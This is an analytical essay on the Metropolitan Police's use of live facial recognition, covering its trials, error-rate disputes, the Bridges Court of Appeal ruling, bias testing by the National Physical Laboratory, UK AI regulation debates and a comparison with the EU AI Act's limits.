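# The Metropolitan Police's facial recognition in UK debates on AI accountability

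## 2016 to 2020: the Met's trials and the first accountability arguments

The Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) polices Greater London, except the City of London, and is Britain's largest police force. It began using live facial recognition (LFR) at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016. The software, supplied by the Japanese company NEC, compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of images of people the police want to find. The Met chose where to use LFR and whom to put on the watchlist, and no Act of Parliament expressly authorised the practice.

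The Met's record has since become a standard example in British arguments about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Defenders cite it to show that existing laws and regulators can manage a new technology, and critics cite it to show that they can't. Police also use facial recognition retrospectively, comparing a stored image with a police database after the event, and on the spot, when an officer photographs someone with a phone. Most of the argument is about live facial recognition (LFR), because it processes the face of everyone who walks past, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police.

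### How live facial recognition works

Officers first compile the watchlist from custody photographs and other police sources. The software turns each picture into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. Cameras then film a street or an entrance, and the software makes a template of each face in the live video and compares it with the ones on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score passes a set threshold, the system raises an alert and shows an officer the two pictures side by side. If the officer thinks they show the same person, colleagues on the street may stop that person and check their identity. In the Met's trials, the software discarded the templates of people who matched nobody on the watchlist, and the Met kept data on matches for 30 days.

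The threshold is a policy choice as much as a technical setting. If the police lower it, they find more of the people they are looking for and also stop more of the wrong people. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but the Court of Appeal, in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), noted that most systems let the user change it at will.

### The law the Met relied on

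The Met set out its legal position in a "legal mandate" dated July 2018. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) found that most of the laws the Met listed regulate live facial recognition without giving anyone the power to use it. That power had to come from the common law, the judge-made rules that allow police to protect life and property, keep order, prevent offences and bring offenders to justice. The Met also cited the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, which covers surveillance cameras in general.

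Several laws set conditions on police use of facial recognition. The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. Any interference with that right must be proportionate and "in accordance with the law", meaning it must rest on accessible, foreseeable rules with safeguards against arbitrary use. The Data Protection Act 2018 treats facial biometrics as sensitive data, which police may process without consent only where strictly necessary, and it requires a written assessment before any high-risk processing. The Surveillance Camera Code of Practice, issued under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, calls for human intervention before any decision that harms someone. Police must have regard to the code, but a breach does not in itself make them liable, and the commissioner who oversaw it had no power to enforce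 it. The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires every public authority to have due regard to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality.

The Home Office considered this a sufficient framework. Hannah Couchman of the civil liberties group Liberty told Fussey and Murray that it was more like a Venn diagram, in which the police laid existing statutes over one another and claimed that the overlap gave them permission.

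### The Essex study

Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both at the University of Essex, had unusual access to the Met's trials. The Met ran ten test deployments between 2016 and February 2019, and Fussey observed the last six, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. He sat in the control rooms, attended briefings and debriefings and talked to officers on the street, while Murray led the legal analysis of the Met's documents. The Met did not refuse any interview requests, and it chose not to use its right of reply after seeing a draft. Several news outlets reported that the Met had commissioned the study, but the Economic and Social Research Council, a public research funder, funded it. The University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) presented it as the first independently funded academic report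 on a UK force's use of the technology.

Over the six deployments the system raised 46 alerts, of which Fussey and Murray could analyse 42. Officers rejected 16 of these after looking at the pictures. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four of them in the crowd. They checked the identities of the remaining 22 and found that the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

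Officers had compared the pictures and believed the match in all 22 cases, and they were wrong in nearly two-thirds. Twenty-two stops is a small sample, and a longer trial might have produced quite a different proportion. But Fussey and Murray also saw how the mistakes came about. Some control-room officers radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding, and an attempted stop followed every time. At the second Romford deployment, street officers with handheld devices often overruled a control-room decision to leave someone alone, but never a decision to stop someone. Fussey and Murray called this a "presumption to intervene". The finding is serious because the Met had answered worries about error by saying that an officer, never the computer, made the decision.

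Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would hold the trials unlawful. The common law powers that formed their legal basis were too general for people to know when the police might scan their faces, and the Met had published no clear guidance online. Five deployments had also taken place before the date on the legal mandate, and Fussey and Murray could not tell whether an earlier version existed.

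The watchlists, which ranged from 306 to 2,401 entries, were similarly loose. "Wanted" covered both people whom a court had ordered the police to arrest and people the police only wished to question. Staff assembled each entry by hand from separate databases and could not keep the lists current. Officers stopped some people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones that probably would not have put them on the list.

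The Met described LFR as overt policing that depended on public consent. It used signs and leaflets to tell people where and when it was scanning, but gave much less information about why, or whom it was looking for. Avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the road or, at one site, walking an extra 18 minutes, and officers sometimes treated avoidance as suspicious. People in Romford were subjects of both an experiment and a police operation and, unlike volunteers in an experiment, could not walk away without penalty.

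Police in Berlin had used volunteers for their watchlists. The Met's evaluators ran a volunteer-only trial in April 2019 but said it taught them little about real policing. That is a fair reason for testing on the street at some point, though the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body set up by the Mayor, observed that simulations could have supplied the basic error rates first. Testing on the street did not settle whether LFR was useful, either, and Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for answering that question. According to Computer Weekly, Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and her co-author Li later objected that the official 2019 evaluation offered no concrete evidence for its conclusion that LFR would make London safer.

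### 81 per cent or 0.1 per cent

Eight of the 42 alerts (19 per cent) were confirmed matches. Reporters treated the other 81 per cent as the error rate, and Davies (2019), writing for ABC News, described the study as claiming that 81 per cent of the people flagged were innocent. The Met replied that its system made a mistake in one case in a thousand, or 0.1 per cent. Its deputy assistant commissioner, Duncan Ball, called the study's tone "negative and unbalanced". Both figures were based on much the same mistakes but, as the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff explained to Verdict, the 81 per cent is a share of alerts and the 0.1 per cent is a share of faces scanned.

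| Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts without a confirmed match ÷ all alerts (34 ÷ 42) | 81% | How many alerts failed to lead to a confirmed match? |
| Wrong people ÷ completed identity checks (14 ÷ 22) | 64% | When officers stopped someone, how often was it the wrong person? |
| Alerts officers rejected ÷ all alerts (16 ÷ 42) | 38% | How often did officers disbelieve the system? |
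| False alerts ÷ all faces scanned | 0.1% | How likely is a passer-by to set off a false alert? |

The trial evidence shows only that between 33 per cent (14 of 42) and 81 per cent of the alerts were wrong. Identity checks disproved 14 alerts and confirmed eight. The 81 per cent figure also counts as errors the 16 alerts that officers rejected without an identity check and the four for people who were lost in the crowd. Fussey and Murray warned against assuming that the system had been right only eight times. Many of the rejected alerts were no doubt errors, since some pairs of pictures plainly differed in age or sex.

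The Met's figure has a different weakness, which is that it gives almost no indication of how likely an alert is to be correct. If all 34 unconfirmed alerts count as errors, a rate of 0.1 per cent implies that about 34,000 faces passed the cameras. If nobody in that crowd had been on the watchlist, the system would still have raised the 34 false alerts and the rate per face would still have been 0.1 per cent, but every alert would have been wrong. Because people on a watchlist are rare in any crowd, a high proportion of alerts can be mistaken even when the rate per face is very low.

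The rate per face is useful to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, while the rate per alert is useful to an officer deciding how far to trust an alert and to the person about to be stopped. Neither rate covers the wanted people the system misses. When the Met launched operational LFR in January 2020, it said the cameras identified 70 per cent of suspects, DIGIT reported. Ordinary deployments can't test such a claim, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed undetected. To test it, the Met had to plant people in the crowd, and it kept a separate "blue" list of police and technical staff to monitor the system's performance.

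The number of false alerts per face became the official measure. According to Essex Police (2026), the national requirement is now fewer than one false alert per 1,000 faces, and the Met's later figures are still calculated per face.

### Calls for legislation

Fussey and Murray had limited their conclusions to the Met's trials and left open whether police should use LFR at all, but campaigners went further. In *Damning independent report on Metropolitan Police facial recognition* (2019), Big Brother Watch called the study "definitive" and told the Met to give up LFR or face the group in court. Tony Arbour, a Conservative member of the London Assembly, defended the trials, telling the Enfield Independent that their purpose was to find and fix such problems.

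Two weeks after the study appeared, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, in *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* (2019), called for a moratorium on trials until the government had introduced a legislative framework, rules for conducting trials and a system of oversight. The MPs pointed out that the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 regulates police use of DNA and fingerprints but does not cover faces. They also connected LFR with the police's continued retention of custody photographs. In 2012 the High Court had ruled against the Met for keeping photographs of unconvicted people indefinitely, but seven years later police forces still held such photographs and could draw watchlists from them.

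The Home Office minister, Baroness Williams, told the committee that the police were acting within their powers and that she was "not personally concerned" about legality. The courts at first agreed with her, and in September 2019 the High Court dismissed a challenge to South Wales Police, the other force that had been testing LFR. In January 2020 the Met moved from trials to operational use.

A month later the Met's commissioner, Cressida Dick, asked the government for an "enabling legislative framework", with public consultation and a debate in Parliament, to set out what police should and should not do with new technology. "Give us the law and we'll work within it," she said, according to ITPro's *London police chief calls for AI legal framework*. Critics could now quote the head of the force on the need for a statute, though she wanted a law for something her officers were already doing,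 while the committee's MPs wanted police to stop until the law was in place. Paul Wiles, the Biometrics Commissioner, who oversaw police use of DNA and fingerprints, thought that Parliament should decide whether police ought to use LFR at all. He said so that same month in a public correction, after the Met's equality assessment had listed him as a supporter of the concept, as Thompson (2020) reported in *MPS called up on false claim of LFR support*.

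Dick also said that some cheap algorithms had an ethnic bias but that the Met's did not. Six months later, the Court of Appeal considered what a police force must do before relying on such a belief.

### The Bridges ruling

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner backed by Liberty, challenged South Wales Police's use of facial recognition in court. He had been near the force's cameras twice, on a Cardiff shopping street before Christmas 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March, and was not on a watchlist. He lost in the High Court, but on 11 August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed his appeal on three of five grounds.

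The judges accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise law behind them. They distinguished LFR from ordinary police photographs and CCTV because it was new and automatically processed sensitive data about large numbers of people of no interest to the police. They did not require a statute. A force's own published policies could count as "law" for this purpose if they put real limits on what officers might do, but South Wales Police's policies failed that test in two places.

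The court called the first defect the "who question". One of the force's documents allowed a watchlist to include people wanted for offences, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges said the last category could cover anyone of interest to the police. A later document left that category out, which did little to clarify the rules. One watchlist used on the shopping street had in effect included every suspect in the force's area.

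The gap was plainer on the "where question". When asked what governed the choice of location, the force's barrister could say little more than that the force had used facial recognition at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which described past practice but set no rule. The judges suggested that a rule might, for example, require officers to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location.

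Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) describes the benefits of LFR as "potentially great" and its impact on him as "minor". The ruling therefore does not make LFR unlawful in itself, but the court weighed the benefits against the effect on one man, although the force may have scanned some 500,000 faces.

The equality ground applies well beyond facial recognition. The High Court had found "an air of unreality" in the complaint because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, because the equality duty governs how an authority reaches a decision and exists to make the authority find out what it might otherwise overlook. Parliament created the original race equality duty after the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry of 1999, which examined the Met's failed investigation of a Black teenager's murder and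 found institutional racism. The equality duty lasts as long as the policy does, and an authority cannot delegate it, but it requires only reasonable steps.

South Wales Police offered several answers, including an officer's review of 290 alerts. He had seen no sign of ethnic bias, since 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones concerned people he classed as "white north European". But to know whether the software erred more often with other people, he needed to know how many of them had walked past. Their 1.5 per cent of the false alerts was three times their share of the crowd if they made up 0.5 per cent of it, but less than a third of their share if they made up 5 per cent. The force could not know, because the system deleted the data of everyone who did not match, a safeguard that the court regarded as crucial. The judges concluded that someone had to test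 the software in another way.

A manager from the supplier, NEC, gave evidence that the company had trained the algorithm on a wide range of ethnicities and on roughly equal numbers of men and women. NEC would not release the details, which it considered commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable, but said the police could not meet their own duty by relying on a supplier's assurance. The force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An officer checked every alert, but the judges said that people also misidentify strangers and that this check did not supply the missing information about the software. They also rejected the idea that a trial deserves more leeway, saying that, if anything, the police should find out about bias before or during the trial.

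Lawyers disagreed about how much Bridges had won. Tomlinson (2020) called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology and stressed the stakes of police using it nationally without limits on their discretion. In Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020), a barrister described it as a narrow victory. That seems right on the Article 8 points, because a force could cure both defects by writing better policies. The lesson for public bodies that buy AI is more demanding, because a body that cannot inspect a product needs either to have it tested independently or, before signing the contract, to secure the right to test it. If it has done neither, it can't use the vendor's trade secrets as an excuse.

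The Met was not a party to the case, but the judges said they hoped that every force planning to use LFR would do everything reasonable to make sure its software had no racial or gender bias. The Met and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test their software. The Met now also refers the public to written procedures on who can be on a watchlist and how it decides where to use LFR, the two matters on which South Wales Police had lost. The Met wrote those procedures itself, and in 2026 the High Court ruled on a challenge by Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo to its use of LFR.

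## 2021 to 2024: the Met as a test of pro-innovation AI regulation

The Bridges ruling left police forces to write their own rules for live facial recognition and to check their own software for bias, and Parliament had added no rules of its own. Over the next three years, the Met became a test of whether this arrangement was a gap in the law or a sensible way to govern a fast-changing technology. The government considered it a sensible approach for AI in general.

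### The "Wild West" and the White Paper

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee took the first view. In March 2022 it reported on AI in the justice system, mostly in policing, where it said it had uncovered "a new Wild West", according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. The committee's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022) said more than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes had a role in governing these tools. The peers could not work out who was responsible for what. They wanted legislation to set general principles, a national body to certify products before police bought them, a mandatory register of algorithms and a duty of candour on the police.

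The Home Office was happier with the existing arrangements. In a debate that November, recorded in Hansard's *Technology Rules* (2022), the committee's chair, Baroness Hamwee, said the government's response had left the peers "disheartened". The minister told them that the choice of technology was an operational matter for chief constables, and that a range of bodies already advised and oversaw them. The government had also argued that people could always go to court. Hamwee replied that a court case takes determination and money, and that a judgment is no substitute for a systematic evaluation. Edward Bridges's case supports her. He won more than two and a half years after he first passed the cameras, and the ruling dealt with one force's policies.

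In March 2023 the government adopted much the same approach for the whole economy. Its *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, known as the AI White Paper, set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields, focusing on how people used AI rather than on the technology itself. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law, because they thought rigid requirements on businesses could hold back innovation. They expected to require regulators by law to have due regard to the principles later, but would drop the idea if the voluntary approach worked.

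This is a reasonable way to deal with a technology with thousands of uses, but police facial recognition was a hard case for it. The White Paper pointed out that a chatbot that summarises an article poses very different risks from one that gives medical advice, and a regulator that knows the field can tell the difference. No single regulator covered police facial recognition. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) dealt with data, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) with discrimination, and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner with the camera code. The worry about burdening businesses also has little bearing on a police force, which can stop and arrest people. And regulating uses assumes that somebody has already decided which uses to allow, which was still in dispute for facial recognition.

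### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Met's best evidence that it could govern itself was a test it commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) after Bridges, with Home Office money. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) examined the NEC software that the Met and South Wales Police were then using.

The NPL recruited 405 volunteers, mostly through agencies that supply film extras, along with police cadets. In July and August 2022 the volunteers walked repeatedly through the crowds at four of the Met's deployments in central London and one in Cardiff. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every walk, so the researchers knew who had passed the cameras and when. South Wales Police had lacked this information in Bridges. The researchers later ran the recorded video against about 178,000 custody images,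 split evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women. They used a list about 20 times the size of any police watchlist because the software makes too few mistakes against an ordinary list to compare groups.

At the supplier's default threshold of 0.60, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time, up from about 72 per cent in earlier trials. The rate was 91 per cent for Asian volunteers, 89 per cent for white volunteers and 86 per cent for Black volunteers. It was lowest for Black women, at 83 per cent. Mansfield did not find these differences statistically significant, though the result for Black women narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent cut-off. If the software treated everyone alike, chance would produce a gap that large 5.1 per cent of the time. The software did significantly worse with people under 21, but most of them were cadets who came on the busiest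 day, when taller people could hide shorter ones from the camera.

The differences were much larger among people the software mistook for someone on the watchlist.

| Threshold | Correct recognition rate | People falsely identified | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
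| 0.56 | 94% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

(The 89 per cent figure comes from a second run at 0.60 with looser settings for detecting faces, which also raised the number of people falsely identified to seven.)

At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely identified were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 per cent of the walks. White volunteers made 45 per cent of the walks and accounted for three of the 33. This imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 0.60 Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance, and he recommended that police use 0.60 or higher where they could. All six people falsely identified at 0.60 were Black or Asian, but six people are too few to show whether the software was fair.

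Mansfield also used the volunteers' photographs to estimate false matches against a typical Met watchlist of 10,000 images. At the higher threshold of 0.60, the software would falsely match about one in 4,300 Black men, one in 4,700 Black women and one in 4,600 Asian men, but fewer than one in 10,000 white people or Asian women. Mansfield counted a system as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant or made virtually no difference in practice. That standard is sensible for one afternoon in Oxford Street, but small differences add up if the police scan millions of faces.

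Both sides could quote the results. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* stressed that at some settings the demographic differences were not significant. Big Brother Watch (2023) said the test had confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that police could mitigate through their choice of settings. On race, both describe the same table. The claim about sex is weaker, since even at the 0.56 setting the software falsely identified 16 women and 17 men.

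The table also shows that lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would have raised the recognition rate from 85 to 94 per cent. A force therefore has an operational reason to choose the lower setting, at which errors fall mainly on Black people. The Met had a good reason not to lower it, but no statute set a minimum threshold.

### The Met's case to MPs

On 24 May 2023, less than three weeks after the Met used live facial recognition at the King's coronation, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took evidence on policing for its inquiry into AI governance. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) contains the fullest statement of the Met's position in these years, given by Lindsey Chiswick, the force's director of intelligence, who also led on facial recognition for police chiefs nationally.

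Chiswick described safeguards that the Met had largely adopted for itself. A superintendent or more senior officer approved each deployment based on an "intelligence case" for that place. Staff drew up a new watchlist each time, usually of 8,000 or 9,000 images, and deleted it afterwards. The system blurred the faces of passers-by on the operators' screen. The Met also followed guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, and five conditions set by the London Policing Ethics Panel.

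Chiswick reported six deployments so far that year, with four correct alerts, no false ones and two arrests. Computer Weekly's *Met Police director of intelligence defends facial recognition* put the number of faces scanned at roughly 84,600. At the NPL's estimated rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces, the Met would have had about 14 false alerts, so its results were considerably better than the test predicted, perhaps because it used a higher threshold. The evidence of benefit was weaker. When Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked whether she could show an increase in arrests and convictions against a baseline, Chiswick could give only the number of arrests.

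She wanted fewer regulatory bodies asking better questions. She argued that adding layers produced separate oversight of surveillance, biometrics and data, when facial recognition involved all three. She also opposed a separate law for each technology, because it would be out of date by the time Parliament passed it. "Broader is probably better," she said, though she accepted that the law would eventually have to change to keep pace with AI.

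The Lords committee had complained of the same clutter, so the Met and its critics agreed on that point. But Chiswick had more trouble explaining who would ask the better questions. When Stringer asked whether anyone checked what the Met told the public about the technology, she cited the NPL test, which the Met had commissioned. Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, pointed out that the ICO's guidance to the Met was not the same as scrutiny. Chiswick replied that the ICO examined how the Met handled data, but she could not say whether it would take on the commissioner's wider role.

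### The deleted watchlists

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked for a demographic breakdown of the Met's watchlist. Chiswick said there wasn't one because staff chose categories of crime rather than individuals, the Met deleted the list within 24 hours, and keeping the data to analyse it served no policing purpose. She added that the Met would never put together a list that was 90 per cent one group. Butler asked how the Met could know that without measuring it.

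Butler was asking for totals, but Chiswick explained why the Met could not keep the list. Her point about privacy was fair, since police should not store thousands of custody photographs for longer than necessary. Staff could still have counted the people on the list by ethnicity, sex and age before deleting it, and kept only the numbers.

The totals matter for two reasons. First, a watchlist drawn from custody records reflects whom the police have arrested, and Caroline Russell, a Green member of the London Assembly, told Computer Weekly that the disproportionate use of stop and search would carry over into it. Second, Mansfield explained in the Met's own evidence that the make-up of the watchlist affects how false alerts are distributed across groups. To estimate the rates for a typical Met deployment, he had to assume that the list matched the force's arrest figures. The Met was therefore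 relying on a fairness estimate for an assumed watchlist, and it kept no record that would let anyone compare that watchlist with the real ones. Mansfield suggested running the volunteers' photographs against a particular watchlist before using it on the street.

### What the critics wanted from the White Paper

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, saw advantages in the White Paper's plan to regulate AI by context. But he told the MPs that the plan relied on existing regulation, and that there was none for biometrics. Some 30 bodies already had a role in the field, and he couldn't see how the government's offer of a set of principles and some central coordination would improve matters. He also said regulators would need money, and gave the Civil Aviation Authority's annual revenue of £140 million as an indication of the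 scale.

Marion Oswald, a lawyer at the Alan Turing Institute and Northumbria University, chaired an independent committee that advised West Midlands Police on its data projects. She called the White Paper "a good first step" but thought it unsafe to leave police forces to work out what its high-level principles meant. The principle of "explainability", for example, does not specify what an officer needs to know when an alert appears on a phone. Oswald cited the NPL's result at 0.56 to argue that officers cannot judge a match properly unless they understand the system's settings and likely errors. She wanted a statutory framework with an independent body to review each tool from the first idea through to its use.

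Birtwistle praised the police for submitting to the NPL's test but called it a snapshot of one version of one system at a particular setting. The limits Mansfield set out support this view. All five days of testing were sunny, and the volunteers' watchlist photographs were only a day or two old. The NPL left out people of mixed ethnicity and did not test the officers who decide whether to act on an alert. It also did not examine the software's internal workings or audit the data NEC had used to train it.

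Later tests showed that results varied between products. The UK government's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* reports that the NPL found bias in a different algorithm used for retrospective searches of the Police National Database, and that the government asked the police inspectorate to look into it. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* records that the NPL gave another company's live system the same test as NEC's and found no significant demographic differences at two of the three thresholds considered.

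Birtwistle's other objection was that no law clearly required the police to run such a test. The equality duty required them to take reasonable steps to find out about bias, and the Met could say it had done so. But nothing specified the method, the acceptable gap between groups or when a software update required a new test. The Met's 2023 test is good evidence that a force can use this software at a setting where false alerts are rare. It is weaker evidence for the White Paper's model, because it came about through a court ruling, a Home Office grant and a willing police force, and another force might have only the court ruling.

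### A register and a commissioner

The first of two more modest proposals that drew on the Met's case was to make police record their algorithms publicly. The government already had an algorithmic transparency recording standard, a form on which public bodies describe the tools they use, but it was voluntary. In 2022 the Lords committee had wanted to make it compulsory, with penalties for missing entries, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies* (2022). Oswald and Birtwistle supported a compulsory version. Oswald said that nobody had a full picture of what forces were using, and that a register would help them learn from one another. Exemptions could protect sensitive methods.

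The best argument for making the voluntary record compulsory came in December 2023, when the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee questioned the Met and South Wales Police. Lord Filkin asked whether they had completed the record for live facial recognition. Mark Travis of South Wales Police replied that his force had met and exceeded the criteria, but several more questions established that it had not completed the record. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the Met had not either. Chiswick promised to raise this with the national police board that week. A record might have added little to what the Met already published about its deployments. But the Met held itself up as a model of openness, and if it had not completed a voluntary record, there was little reason to expect forces with less-known tools to do so.

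The second proposal was to keep the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have abolished the post and repealed the government's duty to publish the surveillance camera code. Chiswick thought fewer bodies would probably help. The commissioner, Fraser Sampson, warned MPs that the bill did not address police accountability for facial recognition, and Birtwistle said some of the commissioner's functions would not pass to another regulator. Birtwistle also argued that the court in Bridges had found the framework insufficient even with the code in place, so removing the code could only weaken it.

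That is a good argument for keeping the code, but less clearly one for keeping a separate commissioner, who could not enforce it. Birtwistle would have given the ICO a new biometrics function, with power to set standards and assess proportionality. He objected that the government proposed to remove the old body without creating this function. The bill fell in May 2024, when Parliament closed for the general election, and the commissioner's post survived.

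### The question of legal authority

At the December hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a former director of Liberty, also raised the same objection as Fussey and Murray, that the Acts the Met cited gave it no power to scan faces. Chiswick agreed, but said the Bridges judgments had found the common law sufficient. By then Chiswick had better results to report, with two false alerts in 19 deployments and seven arrests in one evening in Croydon, including that of a person wanted on suspicion of rape.

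Karen Yeung, the Birmingham professor who had criticised the Met's early trials, accepted that the software was improving and that the police were trying to act responsibly. She was concerned about the watchlists, one of which had held 9,700 images at Oxford Circus, and wanted to know how the Met had justified including each image. Chiswick and Travis confirmed that they selected people by category. Chiswick added that how serious an offence was depended partly on the area, since persistent shoplifting was serious to a shopkeeper on Oxford Street. That may be good local policing, but it means the police decide how serious an offence must be before they scan a crowd for the suspect.

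In a letter to the Home Secretary in January 2024, the Lords committee said it was deeply concerned about the spread of live facial recognition without proper scrutiny, and called for legislation. The Commons committee drew more general lessons. In an interim report in August 2023, it listed bias and privacy among twelve challenges for AI governance and urged the government to introduce a focused AI bill. In its final report in May 2024, it advised the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach proved insufficient.

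The next government, under Labour, kept the White Paper's main idea. In 2025 ministers repeated that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

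## The EU AI Act: how its limits compare with the Met's practice

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans those that legislators thought unacceptable, including most police use of live facial recognition. The Act does not bind the Met, because the UK left the EU before the Act became law, but it gave the Met's critics and defenders something to compare British practice with.

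The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act banned police use of live facial recognition in public places, except to find victims, prevent attacks and catch suspects. According to Asress Gikay's *Divergent Approaches to Regulating Live Facial Recognition*, the suspect's alleged crime had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, and police needed approval from a judge or an independent authority. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states restored them that December, but only for listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

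The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and six months later authorities gained the power to fine offenders. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these rules. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the only new bans concern AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments also delayed the duties for "high-risk" AI, the category below banned uses, from August 2026 to December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Those duties cover retrospective facial recognition and add some safeguards to live use.

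### What the Act bans and allows

Article 5(1)(h) of the Act concerns "real-time remote biometric identification". It bans police from using such a system, but does not ban companies from selling one or police from installing the cameras. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) set out four further conditions, all of which must apply:

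1. The system identifies people remotely, without their active involvement. Passengers who step up to a biometric ticket gate are actively involved. People who walk past a camera are not, even if they have read a sign about it, so the Met's signs would make no difference.
2. It works in real time. A search made after the person has probably left the place falls outside the ban.
3. The place is open to the public, such as a street, a shop, a station or a ticketed concert.
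4. The purpose is law enforcement. A shopping centre may scan for shoplifters on its own account without breaking this rule, but not at the request of the police.

The ban may also cover some operator-initiated facial recognition, if an officer covertly photographs someone with a phone and searches a database at once.

Police may still use a live system where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a person suspected or convicted of one of the 16 kinds of crime listed in Annex II of the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

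The list includes terrorism, murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, organised or armed robbery, sabotage, environmental crime, and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons. It leaves out burglary, fraud and ordinary theft.

Police can use these exceptions only after their member state passes a law setting out which of the purposes and crimes it covers. Without such a law, they may not use live facial recognition at all. National laws may be stricter than the Act but not looser.

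Where a national law allows it, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", within limits on place, time and the people affected. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They must also report each use to two national regulators.

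In one of the European Commission's examples of what police may not do, officers park a van with cameras outside a football stadium and scan for people on a watchlist. The list includes people suspected of crimes ranging from serious offences to fraud and burglary, people of interest for intelligence purposes, and vulnerable people. This closely resembles the watchlist policy that the Court of Appeal criticised in Bridges. Police could lawfully search for some of the people on the list, but the Commission considers the operation unlawful because the list is not specific enough and has no connection with the match.

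In another example, police know roughly what a burglar looks like and scan one neighbourhood for one weekend. That search is targeted and brief, but still unlawful because burglary is not one of the crimes the Act lists. Police also may not scan a festival crowd in the hope of finding wanted people. They might be allowed to scan it if they had a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to think he would be there.

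### A Met deployment under the EU conditions

The Met used live facial recognition in Camden, in north London, in 2023. Chiswick told that year's hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Met chose Camden because of gang crime, knife-enabled robbery, a shooting at a church in nearby Euston, and violence against women and girls linked to the area's nightlife. The Met followed its usual procedure, with a superintendent's approval and a watchlist that typically held 8,000 or 9,000 images. The watchlist included people wanted on court warrants and left out those unlikely to be in the area.

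If Camden were in an EU country, the deployment would compare with the Act as follows.

| EU condition | What the Met did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, real-time police use in a public place | Compared passers-by with a watchlist, using cameras on a van | The ban applies, so the police need an exception |
| A permitted purpose and a listed crime | Looked for people wanted for robbery and other crimes, or on court warrants | Passes for some people on the list, fails for others |
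| A specifically targeted individual | Chose people by type of crime | Fails |
| Limits on place and time | Scanned one area during one operation | Probably passes |
| A national law | Relied on common law and its own policies | Fails; national law would also decide which listed crimes qualify |
| Approval by a judge or independent authority | Had a superintendent approve it | Fails; national law would name the authority |
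| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Assessed data protection and the impact on the community | Passes in part |
| Registration | Had no EU database to use | Easy to satisfy |
| No harmful decision based on the system alone | Had an officer compare the pictures before any stop | Passes |

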